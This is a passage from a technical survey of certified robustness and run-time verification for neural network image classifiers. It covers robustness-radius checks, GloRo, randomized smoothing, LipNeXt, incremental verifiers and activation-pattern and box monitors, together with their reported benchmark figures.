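| Misclassified | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |
| FGSM, distance 0.1 | 0.0055 | 0.0017 |
| FGSM, distance 0.05 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0021 | 0.0003 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |

### Rejecting inputs with a small radius

The simplest use of these numbers is to reject every input whose radius is below a threshold. This needs only one call to the verifier, which only has to check whether the radius exceeds the threshold, not compute its exact value. On the MNIST network, a call took about 0.23 seconds.

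With a threshold of 0.01, the check rejected 75 of 100 misclassified images and 3 of 100 correctly classified ones. It also rejected at least 95 of every 100 adversarial examples. A threshold of 0.006 would have rejected none of the correctly classified images but only 49 of the misclassified ones, while 0.014 would have rejected 97 misclassified images but also 13 correctly classified ones.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on randomly chosen images and obtained similar rates, 80 and 4 per cent. This is weaker confirmation for the errors than it appears, because the network misclassifies only 138 of the 10,000 test images, so any two samples of 100 errors must share at least 62.

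The rates from the first sample allow an estimate for the whole test set. The network's accuracy is 98.62 per cent, so it gives 9,862 correct answers and 138 wrong ones. The check would reject about

0.03 × 9,862 ≈ 296 correct answers and 0.75 × 138 ≈ 104 wrong answers.

About 9,566 correct answers and 34 or 35 wrong ones remain. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 1.38 per cent to about 0.36 per cent, but the system rejects 4 per cent of its answers, and nearly three-quarters of those were correct.

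These estimates depend on the small-sample rates holding for the full set. Three rejections in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, so between 60 and 840 correct answers could be lost. The error rate among accepted answers is less sensitive to this uncertainty, and would be 0.38 per cent even if 840 correct answers were lost.

The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the network was only 73.66 per cent accurate. Correctly classified images still had larger radii on average than misclassified ones, but FGSM examples were almost indistinguishable from correctly classified images by radius. On two other CIFAR-10 networks in the study, FGSM examples at distance 0.1 had a larger average radius than correctly classified images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the networks' low accuracy. More accurate CIFAR-10 networks used types of layers that the verifiers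 of the time could not handle.

This is an early result on small networks. Correctly classified images had a larger average radius than misclassified ones on all 34 networks in the study, which is encouraging, though each average comes from ten images. The paper also does not compare the radius with the network's confidence, which requires no extra computation and might catch many of the same errors.

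Faster verifiers would shorten the quarter of a second that each call takes. Other researchers avoided the verifier by changing the classifier so that a simple formula gives a certificate, which is a guarantee that the class is constant within a stated distance of the input.

### A network with the test built in

Leino and colleagues designed GloRo, a classifier that abstains near decision boundaries. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d changes a score by at most K·d. When K is small, a small change to the input can change the score only slightly.

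Let yᵢ be the network's score for class i, let Kᵢ be an upper bound on that score's Lipschitz constant, and let j be the class with the highest score. Within a ball of radius ε, the winner's score can fall by at most Kⱼε, and a rival's score can rise by at most Kᵢε. GloRo adds one more output to the network:

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all classes i other than j

If yⱼ is greater than y⊥, no other class can score higher than class j anywhere in the ball, so the classifier certifies its answer. Otherwise the extra output has the highest score, and the classifier abstains. The constants do not depend on the input, so engineers can compute them once after training. The run-time check then takes little more than a few additions.

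Running this local test on every input also gives a form of global robustness, without a search of the whole domain. Suppose the classifier tests each input at radius ε/2 and abstains when the test fails. If two inputs at most ε apart both passed with different classes, the point halfway between them would be within ε/2 of each, and the underlying network would have to give it both classes. This is impossible, so the classifier with its abstentions satisfies the definition of global robustness that Leino and colleagues proposed.

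The running example shows where the method loses precision. The classifier answers "high" when f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0.5, and its true robustness radius at x = 2 is 1.5. With a single score, the certified radius is the distance from the score to the threshold, divided by K. GloRo bounds K by multiplying the most that each layer can stretch a distance. Here each layer of weights stretches distances by at most √2 and the ReLUs do not stretch them at all, so K ≤ 2. Since f(2) = 1, the certified radius is

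(1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

Part of the loss comes from the bound on K, which is larger than the true Lipschitz constant of 1. Using the true constant would still give a radius of only 0.5, because a global constant allows for the steepest slope anywhere in the domain, and the function is flat between x = 1 and x = 2.

These losses are enormous in ordinary networks. Leino and colleagues calculated a bound of more than ten million for a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network, which makes any certified radius negligible. The bound for a GloRo network was 15.8. It is lower because GloRo training treats abstention as an extra class that is never correct, and so penalizes the network whenever its scores are too close together, or its slope too steep, for a certificate.

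They also proved that a single global constant is not a limitation in principle. If a classifier's answers on a finite set of inputs can be certified with a separate, tighter constant for each input, then another classifier gives the same answers and can be certified with one global constant. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this second classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the GloRo network classified 77.0 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 85.7 per cent for the conventional one. The GloRo network was both correct and certified on 58.4 per cent, at a radius of 36/255. This and later radii are measured in the ℓ₂ norm (straight-line distance) unless another norm is named. Certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds on a graphics card.

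A network can also abstain for an unhelpful reason, such as two very similar classes having close top scores. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) extends GloRo to cover this case. The extended test can certify that a set of top-scoring classes will keep scoring higher than all the others, rather than requiring a single class to keep the highest score.

### Certifying by majority vote

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier and needs no Lipschitz constant. It turns a base classifier f into a new classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for this existing method. The guarantee applies only to g, so f may remain fragile.

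Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer at every point closer to the input than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.64.

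The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. For simplicity, suppose there are only two classes. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Some of the copies that were in the winning class's region will now fall outside it, and the question is how many this could be. The loss is greatest when the region has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that case the winner's probability falls from p_A to

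Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for R when p_B = 1 − p_A. Because the worst case can occur, nobody can derive a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

In the running example, the boundary between "low" and "high" is a single point, x = 0.5, the one-dimensional version of a flat boundary. At x = 2 with σ = 0.5, the boundary is three standard deviations away. The formula gives R = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the exact radius, whereas the GloRo bound gave 0.25. For a real network with curved boundaries, smoothing changes the classifier, and the radius is usually not exact.

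In practice, nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. They run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. They run f on 100,000 new copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From the count, they calculate a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, and set p_B to 1 minus that limit.
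4. If the limit is above one half, they return the class and the radius. Otherwise they abstain.

The guarantee is statistical: for each input, the chance that the procedure returns a false certificate is at most 0.1 per cent. As Leino and colleagues point out, a few certificates may therefore be false when a system checks thousands of inputs.

Sampling also limits the certified radius to about 4σ, even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class. More noise raises this limit but hides more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes.

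The main drawback is the time it takes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, certifying one image with the ResNet-50 network took 110 seconds. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing certified 64.2 per cent of images and GloRo 58.4 per cent, but smoothing took over ten hours for the test set and GloRo took 0.4 seconds. A system that needs only a prediction and no radius can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues obtained an ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds, although the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of images.

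### Recent results on ImageNet

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues tested a sample of 500 images and classified 49 per cent of them correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5, and 37 per cent with a radius of at least 1. Both designs have improved since then.

Much of the progress in smoothing has come from removing noise from the noisy copies before classifying them. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that placing one in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier gives good certificates without training a special classifier. But the cleaned image still differs from the original, and the classifier may never have seen images like it in training.

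Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) address this in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They adjust the noise so that the cleaned image misleads the classifier more, then train the classifier to recognise that image correctly. With a diffusion model of 552 million parameters and a classifier of 87 million, they certified 74 per cent of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 64 per cent at radius 1 and 29 per cent at radius 3.

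These figures come from 100 images, so the 64 per cent has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. The earlier method by Carlini and colleagues, using a classifier fine-tuned on randomly chosen noise, reached 59 per cent in the same comparison. The newer method did better across radii, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Removing the noise in several steps instead of one can lower accuracy on unaltered images, because the extra steps introduce more randomness. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found this with a classifier that was 88.6 per cent accurate before smoothing.

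Lipschitz networks took longer to scale to ImageNet because multiplying the bounds for many layers usually gives a very loose bound for the whole network. One way to avoid this is to build the network from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and so does any product of such layers. However, keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation.

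*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced this computation. Each training step rotates the matrix slightly, and a few matrix multiplications can approximate this rotation accurately. Once per pass through the training data, the method replaces the matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, the network shifts some of its values sideways or up and down. These shifts do not change distances, so the bound of 1 still holds.

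This allowed them to train networks with one and two billion parameters. The larger size classified 57.0 per cent of ImageNet images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, and was both correct and certified on 41.2 per cent. A separate network of the same size, trained for radius 1, reached 41.0 and 22.4 per cent. These compare with the smoothing results at radius 1 as follows:

| Method | Type of guarantee | Noisy copies per certificate | Correct | Correct and certified |
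|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 99.9% confidence | 100,000 | 57% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 99.9% confidence | 10,000 | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues | Certain | None | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing certifies nearly three times as many images as *LipNeXt*, but it runs two large networks on each of 10,000 copies of every image, while *LipNeXt* runs one network once. For a system that must respond to each camera frame, this difference in computation may matter more than the difference in accuracy.

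Making Lipschitz networks larger raises the certified share, but slowly. Doubling the size from one to two billion parameters raised it at radius 1 from 21.1 to 22.4 per cent. An earlier network, BRONet, has only 86 million parameters but reached 40.7 per cent at radius 36/255 by training on additional synthetic images. The two-billion-parameter network reached 41.2 per cent at that radius without such images.

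The radii are also smaller than they may appear. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Altering every value by one level, which nobody would notice, is a change of size √150,528/255 ≈ 1.52, so a certificate at radius 1 does not cover it.

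A certificate in one norm may offer little protection in another. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces BRONet and reports that a CIFAR-10 version was correct and certified on 70.6 per cent of images at an ℓ₂ radius of 36/255. When attackers could change every value by up to 8/255, an ℓ∞ change, its accuracy fell to 21.0 per cent. Networks trained for ℓ∞ changes had certificates for about 35 per cent of images.

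### Stable answers can be wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a certificate proves the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network can misclassify an image and every similar image in the same way. In Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiment, 25 of 100 misclassified images had a radius above the threshold of 0.01. Raising the threshold to 0.016 would have rejected all 100, but it would also have rejected 24 of 100 correctly classified images.

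Results are usually reported as certified accuracy, which makes this problem hard to see because it counts only images on which the network is both correct and certified. At run time, some wrong answers also receive certificates, and the user cannot tell which certified answers are wrong. The user needs to know how often this happens. The *LipNeXt* network that is certified and correct on 41.2 per cent of images misclassifies 43.0 per cent, but we do not know how many of those wrong answers also have a certificate.

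An attacker can deliberately search for such cases, using the defender's own certification test as a guide. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the altered image. A larger radius means a stronger attack because the wrong answer is certified to be stable across a larger region.

The high rejection rates for adversarial examples on MNIST are less reassuring than they look. Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump search for the smallest successful change, so they tend to stop just beyond the decision boundary, where the robustness radius must be small. FGSM moves the input a fixed distance and can push it further into the wrong region. Its examples had larger radii on the MNIST network, and on CIFAR-10 their radii were about as large as those of correctly classified images. None of these attacks was designed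 to produce a large radius.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the check could look for adversarial examples that pass it. They believe such examples would be hard to find on an accurate network, and they propose a second check to make finding them harder. On 25 of their 34 networks, the radii of correctly classified images were consistent with a normal distribution. The system can therefore keep a list of recent radii and flag an input if its radius makes the list stop fitting that distribution. They did not test either check against an attacker who knew about it.

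Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had seemed to work, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner published a paper on bypassing ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The method of Liu and colleagues proves a lower bound on the radius, but it relies on an empirical pattern to infer that the network is probably wrong when the radius is small, and an attacker may be able to break that pattern.

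A threshold imposes one limit on attackers, whatever they know. Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different classes must be more than 2ε apart if both are robust at radius ε. So if the original image was correctly classified and passes the check, an attacker must change it by more than 2ε to get a wrong answer that also passes. A smaller change can at most cause the system to reject the input.

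How useful this guarantee is depends on ε. With the MNIST threshold of 0.01, the attacker must change at least one pixel by more than 0.02, or about five brightness levels out of 255, which is a very small change. The FGSM attacks in the experiment changed pixels by 0.05 and 0.1, so the guarantee did not rule them out, and their high rejection rate was purely empirical.

The objection is weaker when the specification defines the correct output. In the aircraft example, the network must advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. If a run-time check proves this for all positions consistent with the current sensor readings, the advice is correct as well as stable. This does not work for photographs, which have no such specification.

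## How can run-time verification be made fast enough?

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves about 33 milliseconds to check each frame. The incomplete check by Liu and colleagues took 0.23 seconds, the length of about seven frames, and a radius search needs about nine such checks. Even α-CROWN took the length of about three frames to check each MNIST image.

Seven computers taking turns could start a check on every frame, but each result would still arrive 0.23 seconds after its frame. A car at 100 km/h travels more than six metres in that time, so each check also has to be faster. Since consecutive frames usually look similar, researchers have tried to reuse as much of the proof for one frame as possible when checking the next.

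### A separate specification for each moment

Wei and Liu call this online verification. Let X(t) be the input region at time t, Y(t) the set of acceptable outputs, and fₜ the network, which may go on learning during use. A proof made before deployment would have to establish, for every version fₛ of the network,

fₛ(⋃ₜ X(t)) ⊆ ⋂ₜ Y(t)

This means that every input that could ever occur must produce an output that is acceptable at all times. Online verification replaces this with a smaller claim at each step:

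fₜ(X(t)) ⊆ Y(t)

The offline claim is harder to prove, and it can be false when every online claim is true. Suppose the network is again f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). At first, the inputs lie in [0, 0.5] and the output must not exceed 0.6. Later, the inputs lie in [1, 2] and the limit is 1.2. The output reaches 0.5 in the first period and 1 in the second, so it always stays within the current limit. But the offline claim also applies the earlier limit of 0.6 to the later inputs, so it is false because the output there reaches 1.

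### Following one region through the algorithm

Wei and Liu start from a verifier that combines interval arithmetic with splitting of the input region. In their experiments, splitting regions and bounding the pieces took up to 99.4 per cent of the time. They save work by keeping the splits from the previous step, skipping any piece whose old proof has enough margin to cover the change, and, if only some layers of the network have changed, recalculating only from the first changed layer onwards.

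Their example uses the small network from earlier, where one cut was enough to prove the property on [−5, 3]. The function g(x) = ReLU(−2x) + ReLU(x) reproduces their numbers. The output must lie in [−2, 12].

1. At the first step the verifier cuts the region at −1, as before, and proves both pieces. The outputs lie in [2, 10] on the left piece and in [0, 5] on the right.
2. At the next step the region has grown to [−6, 3]. The algorithm keeps the cut at −1. The right piece has not changed, so its proof still holds, but the left piece is now [−6, −1].
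3. The algorithm looks for spare margin in the old proof of the left piece. The network has a Lipschitz constant of 2, and its outputs on the old piece stayed at least 2 below the limit of 12. The inputs can therefore move by 2/2 = 1 without breaking the limit. They have moved by exactly 1, so the algorithm accepts the piece without bounding it again.
4. Suppose the region then grows to [−6.5, 3]. The left piece now extends 1.5 beyond the one with the proof, so the algorithm has to recalculate, and it finds outputs up to 13. This is a real violation, since g(−6.5) = 13, and the system needs its fallback.

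For an output limit of the form c·y ≤ d, the distance the inputs can safely move is

(d − the largest value of c·y in the old proof) / (‖c‖ · L)

where L is the Lipschitz constant. If there are several limits, the smallest of these distances applies. The network stays the same in this case, so engineers can calculate L before deployment.

The verifier can also create margin by proving more than the current step requires. At the first step, it could have computed bounds for [−6, 0] instead of [−5, −1]. The outputs would then lie in [0, 12], which is still acceptable, and any later piece inside [−6, 0] would need only a containment check. But a larger region has looser bounds, so enlarging it too much makes the proof fail.

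Verifying the enlarged region also takes time, so Wei and Liu suggest doing it in the background while an earlier proof is valid. This works only if the region moves slowly. If a proof takes 0.23 seconds, the input has moved on by seven frames by the time the proof is ready, and the next proof takes another seven. With a single background process, the enlargement must therefore cover about 14 frames of movement. Wei and Liu give a real-time guarantee for several parallel processes, but it assumes a known limit on how far the region can move in one step.

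The same idea works when the network changes and the input region stays the same. The verifier replaces each weight with an interval and proves the property for every network whose weights lie in those intervals. If the weight −2 in g may vary between −2.1 and −1.9, the outputs on [−5, −1] reach at most 10.5, so an update that moves the weight to −2.1 needs no new proof. When training changes only the last layer, the verifier can also store its bounds for the previous layer and start from those.

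### What the "100 times" figure measures

Wei and Liu's main test used a network that predicts a person's movements for a robot. It has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and takes nine inputs (three past velocities in three dimensions). The specification requires the predicted velocities and accelerations to stay within fixed limits. In one simulation of 100 steps, the limit on one input grew by 0.001 per step. In others, training changed the weights by up to about 0.0005 per step. They report these averages:

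| What changes | Work saved by | Time | Share of input region proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input limit | Nothing | 11.2 s | 99.9% |
| One input limit | Old splits | 2.4 s | 100% |
| One input limit | Old splits, Lipschitz margin | 1.4 s | 100% |
| One input limit | Old splits, Lipschitz margin, enlarged regions | 0.95 s | 97.0% |
| All weights | Nothing | 11.6 s | 93.7% |
| All weights | Old splits, weight intervals | 0.43 s | 93.1% |
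| Last layer only | Nothing | 11.4 s | 94.4% |
| Last layer only | Old splits, weight intervals, stored bounds | 0.12 s | 93.7% |

The paper's claim of "up to 100×" comes from the last row, where the ratio is 94. It applies when the input region is fixed and only the last layer changes, by tiny amounts. When the inputs change, as they usually do with a camera, the best ratio is about 12.

The last column matters as much as the times, because a strict system would have to use its fallback whenever any part of the region is undecided. All these shortcuts are sound, since the reused bounds still enclose every possible output. But with both kinds of weight update, the verifier left about 6 per cent of the region undecided on average, with or without the shortcuts. The fastest method that proved the whole region took 1.4 seconds.

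The method was much further from real time on images. Wei and Liu darkened a picture by one brightness level per step and checked robustness to changes of two levels in any pixel. Keeping the old splits reduced the average time from 64 to 37 seconds, which is still the duration of over 1,000 frames. They could not use the margin-based shortcuts because the classifier was not robust and there was often no earlier proof to extend. When the weights changed instead of the picture, the time fell from 75 to 7.8 seconds.

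### Reusing a branch-and-bound search

Wei and Liu's verifier reuses splits of the input region, and verifiers that split on undecided neurons can reuse their splits too. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IVAN, a tool that does this when engineers modify a network they have already verified, for instance by rounding its weights to save memory.

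IVAN stores the tree of splits from the first proof. In the paper's example, the tree has nine nodes. At four of them the bounds were too loose, so the verifier split on a neuron. The other five are leaves, where the proof succeeded. A verifier that started from scratch on the modified network would bound all nine nodes, whereas IVAN starts with the five leaves. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds the first time, which reduces the tree to three leaves. If the proof fails at a leaf, IVAN splits that leaf further.

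This preserves soundness and completeness. Every neuron is either on or off, so the leaves of any such tree cover all the inputs in the region, whatever the weights are. By the same argument, a verifier could start each camera frame from the previous frame's tree, but Ugare and colleagues tested only changes to the weights, and only offline.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast (geometric mean) as the same verifier without reuse. In the best case it was 43 times as fast, taking 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5, because it had reduced a tree of 345 nodes to 28. Most of the benefit came on problems that originally took more than ten seconds. Easy problems took slightly longer because storing the tree takes time. This is a drawback for run-time use, because only the easy problems can be solved in close to the time allowed.

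*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Olive, a tool that ranks the stored subproblems by how likely they are to contain a counterexample, which IVAN does not do. The ranking depends on how far the verifier's bound falls short of a proof and how deep the subproblem is in the tree. Bounds are more accurate after many splits, so a failed proof deep in the tree is more likely to mean a real violation. A greedy version always takes the highest-ranked subproblem next, and a balanced version sometimes tries others in case the old tree is misleading.

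On 1,445 offline problems, Olive's advantage was clearest when a counterexample existed, because the search can stop as soon as it finds one. When the property held, Olive performed about as well as IVAN, as one would expect, since a proof has to settle every subproblem regardless of order. At run time, Olive's ordering of subproblems could trigger the fallback sooner, but it would not make a successful check faster.

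In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the network fixed and reuse results between questions about it. During branch and bound, the verifier often finds that no counterexample exists with a particular combination of neurons on and off. Their method stores these combinations, called conflicts, and uses a solver for true/false logic to rule out matching cases later. A conflict stays valid for any input region inside the original one, because that region contains no new inputs. The method therefore also preserves soundness and completeness.

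A radius search fits this condition well because a check can reuse the conflicts from all larger radii. In an offline test on a small MNIST network, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds per image, but the search finished within the time limit for only 185 of 1,000 images, compared with 160 without reuse. The gain was larger for a spacecraft docking controller, where the verifier repeatedly split the input region and reuse cut the average time from 84 to 44 seconds.

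Conflicts from one camera frame are less useful for the next. Two balls of the same size around different pictures never contain each other, so a conflict found in one is not automatically valid in the other. The verifier would first have to work on a larger region that contains both balls, as Wei and Liu do with their enlarged regions.

### Checking several inputs together

A verifier can prove robustness for several similar inputs at once instead of passing results from one input to the next. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, which verifies small groups of ε-balls together.

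BaVerLy analyses each ball separately through the early layers and merges them at a later layer, where images of the same class have become more alike. Merging them at the input would rarely work, because even the two most similar images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, which is much more than a typical ε. A region containing both balls would therefore include many images that belong to neither, and it would leave more neurons undecided. BaVerLy groups images with similar activation patterns and learns during the run how large the groups should be.

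If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one ball that may be responsible, and BaVerLy checks that ball alone before continuing with the rest. A failed group therefore adds time but does not change any verdict, and the method is sound and complete. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the balls one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast, reducing the verification time from 24 hours to 6.

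These tests ran offline on images that were all available from the start. A camera delivers images one at a time, so in a group of four the first image would wait 100 milliseconds for the last, three times the budget, before any checking began. Grouping would suit a system that checks recorded images later, or one with several cameras that take images simultaneously.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also describe an earlier method that is closer to run-time use, the shared certificates of Fischer and colleagues. Before deployment, the verifier proves that certain sets of values inside the network, called templates, always lead to the same class, which takes several hours. When a new input arrives, the verifier bounds the ball around it layer by layer and stops as soon as the bounds fit inside a template. The method is sound but incomplete, and it saves time only if new inputs resemble the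 training inputs used to build the templates.

### Stopping hopeless checks

Some verification runs reach their time limit without producing an answer. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a classifier to recognise these runs early. Every ten seconds it receives figures such as the current bounds, the number of undecided neurons and the share of branches already proved. If it predicts with at least 99 per cent confidence that the run will not finish within the 600-second limit, the run stops and returns "unknown".

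Stopping runs early in this way reduced the total running time by an average of 64 per cent across three verifiers and eleven benchmarks. The classifier caught 84 per cent of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5 per cent of the solvable runs that lasted longer than ten seconds. On most benchmarks, the verifiers solved at most three fewer problems than before. A verifier that stops early is still sound, because "unknown" is never a false proof, but it is no longer complete.

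Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method offline, on recordings of finished runs. Ten seconds is 300 camera frames, so a run-time version would have to predict failure within milliseconds. Some of the information is available that early, including the first set of bounds and the gap between the two highest class scores. An early prediction would give the fallback more time to act, although the current check would still fail.

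### When there is little to reuse

All the reuse methods depend on the new problem resembling an old one. When a car leaves a tunnel, the next picture may lie far outside every region the verifier has already proved safe, and it has to start again from scratch. When Wei and Liu tested changes up to five times as fast as in their main experiment, most of their shortcuts became less effective. The Lipschitz margin also shrinks in deeper and wider networks, whose Lipschitz constants tend to be larger. The margin is proportional to the gap between the output and its limit, so it is smallest when the system is closest to a violation.

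Large weight updates have the same effect. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2 per cent, IVAN was still between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as starting from scratch. At 10 per cent it was slower on four of five networks, and on one of them it took almost twice as long, because the verifier spent time on splits from the old tree that no longer helped.

Nearly all of these results are averages or totals, so even when reuse works well, the slowest check may still take too long. Suppose 99 checks out of 100 take 10 milliseconds and the last takes 2 seconds. The average is 29.9 milliseconds, which is within the budget, but the slow check finishes 60 frames after its picture. Slow checks are also likely to come at bad moments, because a sudden change in the scene both invalidates the old proofs and requires a quick reaction.

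Engineers can enforce a deadline by stopping the verifier after 33 milliseconds and treating the result as "unknown". This is sound, but the fallback must be able to control the system for as long as the checks keep failing. Engineers can also choose a check that needs about the same amount of calculation for every input, such as bound propagation without splitting or GloRo's comparison of scores. They can then test in advance whether it meets the deadline, but it leaves some robust inputs without a proof.

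## What can a run-time monitor establish without verifying the network?

A run-time monitor only compares the network's current behaviour with a record of earlier behaviour, so it doesn't need the time, special training or thousands of extra runs of the network that proving something about each input takes. If the record contains neuron activations from training, the monitor can warn that an input is unfamiliar. It can also find contradictions between inputs and outputs recorded during use, even when the model's weights are secret.

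A robustness certificate does not indicate whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier assigns one of its classes to every input, so a network trained on handwritten digits will classify a picture of a shirt as a digit. It may even assign the same digit to every point in the ε-ball around that picture.

### Recording activation patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed a monitor for a single ReLU layer close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features:

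1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again. For each image that the network classifies correctly, they add the layer's activation pattern to a set for that class.
2. They enlarge each set with every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a recorded one. The Hamming distance is the number of neurons in which two patterns differ.
3. In use, the monitor looks up the current pattern in the set for the predicted class and warns if it is missing.

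Suppose a layer has four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), and every correctly classified stop sign in the training data produced either 1100 or 1101. A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores this set as a series of yes/no questions: is neuron 1 on, is neuron 2 on, and is neuron 3 off? It has no question about neuron 4, because both values occurred. A lookup takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the set contains.

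To enlarge the set by a Hamming distance of 1, the program drops each question in turn and merges the results. A pattern then passes if it satisfies at least two of the three questions, so 8 of the 16 possible patterns pass instead of 2. At a distance of 2, satisfying one question is enough, and 14 patterns pass. At a distance of 3, every pattern passes, so the monitor never warns. A new image with the pattern 1011 satisfies only the question about neuron 1, so the monitor warns at a distance of 0 or 1, but not at 2.

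Engineers use labelled validation images to choose a distance at which warnings are rare and often coincide with errors. In practice, BDDs can handle about 200 neurons. In wider layers, the monitor includes only the neurons with the most influence on the class score.

On MNIST, the network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images. The rates that Cheng and colleagues report correspond to these numbers per 10,000 images:

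| Hamming distance | Warnings | Errors among them | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 of 119 (31%) | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 of 119 (63%) | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 of 119 (84%) | 0.4% |

The robustness-radius check by Liu and colleagues caught 75 per cent of the errors on its MNIST network and flagged 3 per cent of the correct answers. It seems to separate errors from correct answers more sharply than a pattern monitor does, though the networks differ. It also took over a hundred times as long per image as a pattern monitor, which needed less than 2 milliseconds in a later test.

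For German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for stop signs, using a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. Their percentages are all consistent with a set of 240 images. If they used that many, a distance of 0 gave 79 warnings, 8 of them for errors, while a distance of 3 gave 11 warnings, 6 of them for errors. Raising the distance from 0 to 3 would then have removed 66 of the 71 false alarms but missed two more errors. This is a much better trade-off than on MNIST, but it depends on a handful of images.

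A warning guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within the chosen distance of the input's. Cheng and colleagues argue that this guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. However, it covers only the training data, and the network's answer may still be correct. On MNIST at a distance of 1, 157 of the 201 warnings were about correct answers. When the monitor gives no warning, the input has the same pattern as some training image, or a similar one, but nobody has proved how the network treats the other inputs with that pattern. Region mining aims to prove this.

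### Recording ranges of values

An on/off pattern discards how strongly each neuron responds. The pattern stays the same even if a neuron whose output was between 0.2 and 0.4 throughout training now outputs 50. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) therefore records the smallest and largest value of each neuron for each class. The ranges for a class form a box, and the monitor warns when the current values fall outside it. This works with any activation function, and the check needs only two comparisons per neuron.

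A single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five recorded points for two neurons. Three lie on the left, at (0.1, 1.0), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.5), and two on the right, at (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The smallest box around all five also contains (0.9, 0.9), which is far from all of them. If a clustering algorithm first separates the two groups, the two resulting boxes together cover an eighth of the original box's area. Both research groups use clustering for this reason. Too many clusters make the monitor too strict, since a box around a single point excludes almost every new point.

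Henzinger and colleagues prove that the monitor never rejects an image used to build it. They also prove that a rejected input cannot belong to the predicted class if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input from the known classes would enlarge them. But engineers cannot check convergence for photographs, because it depends on all possible images of a class.

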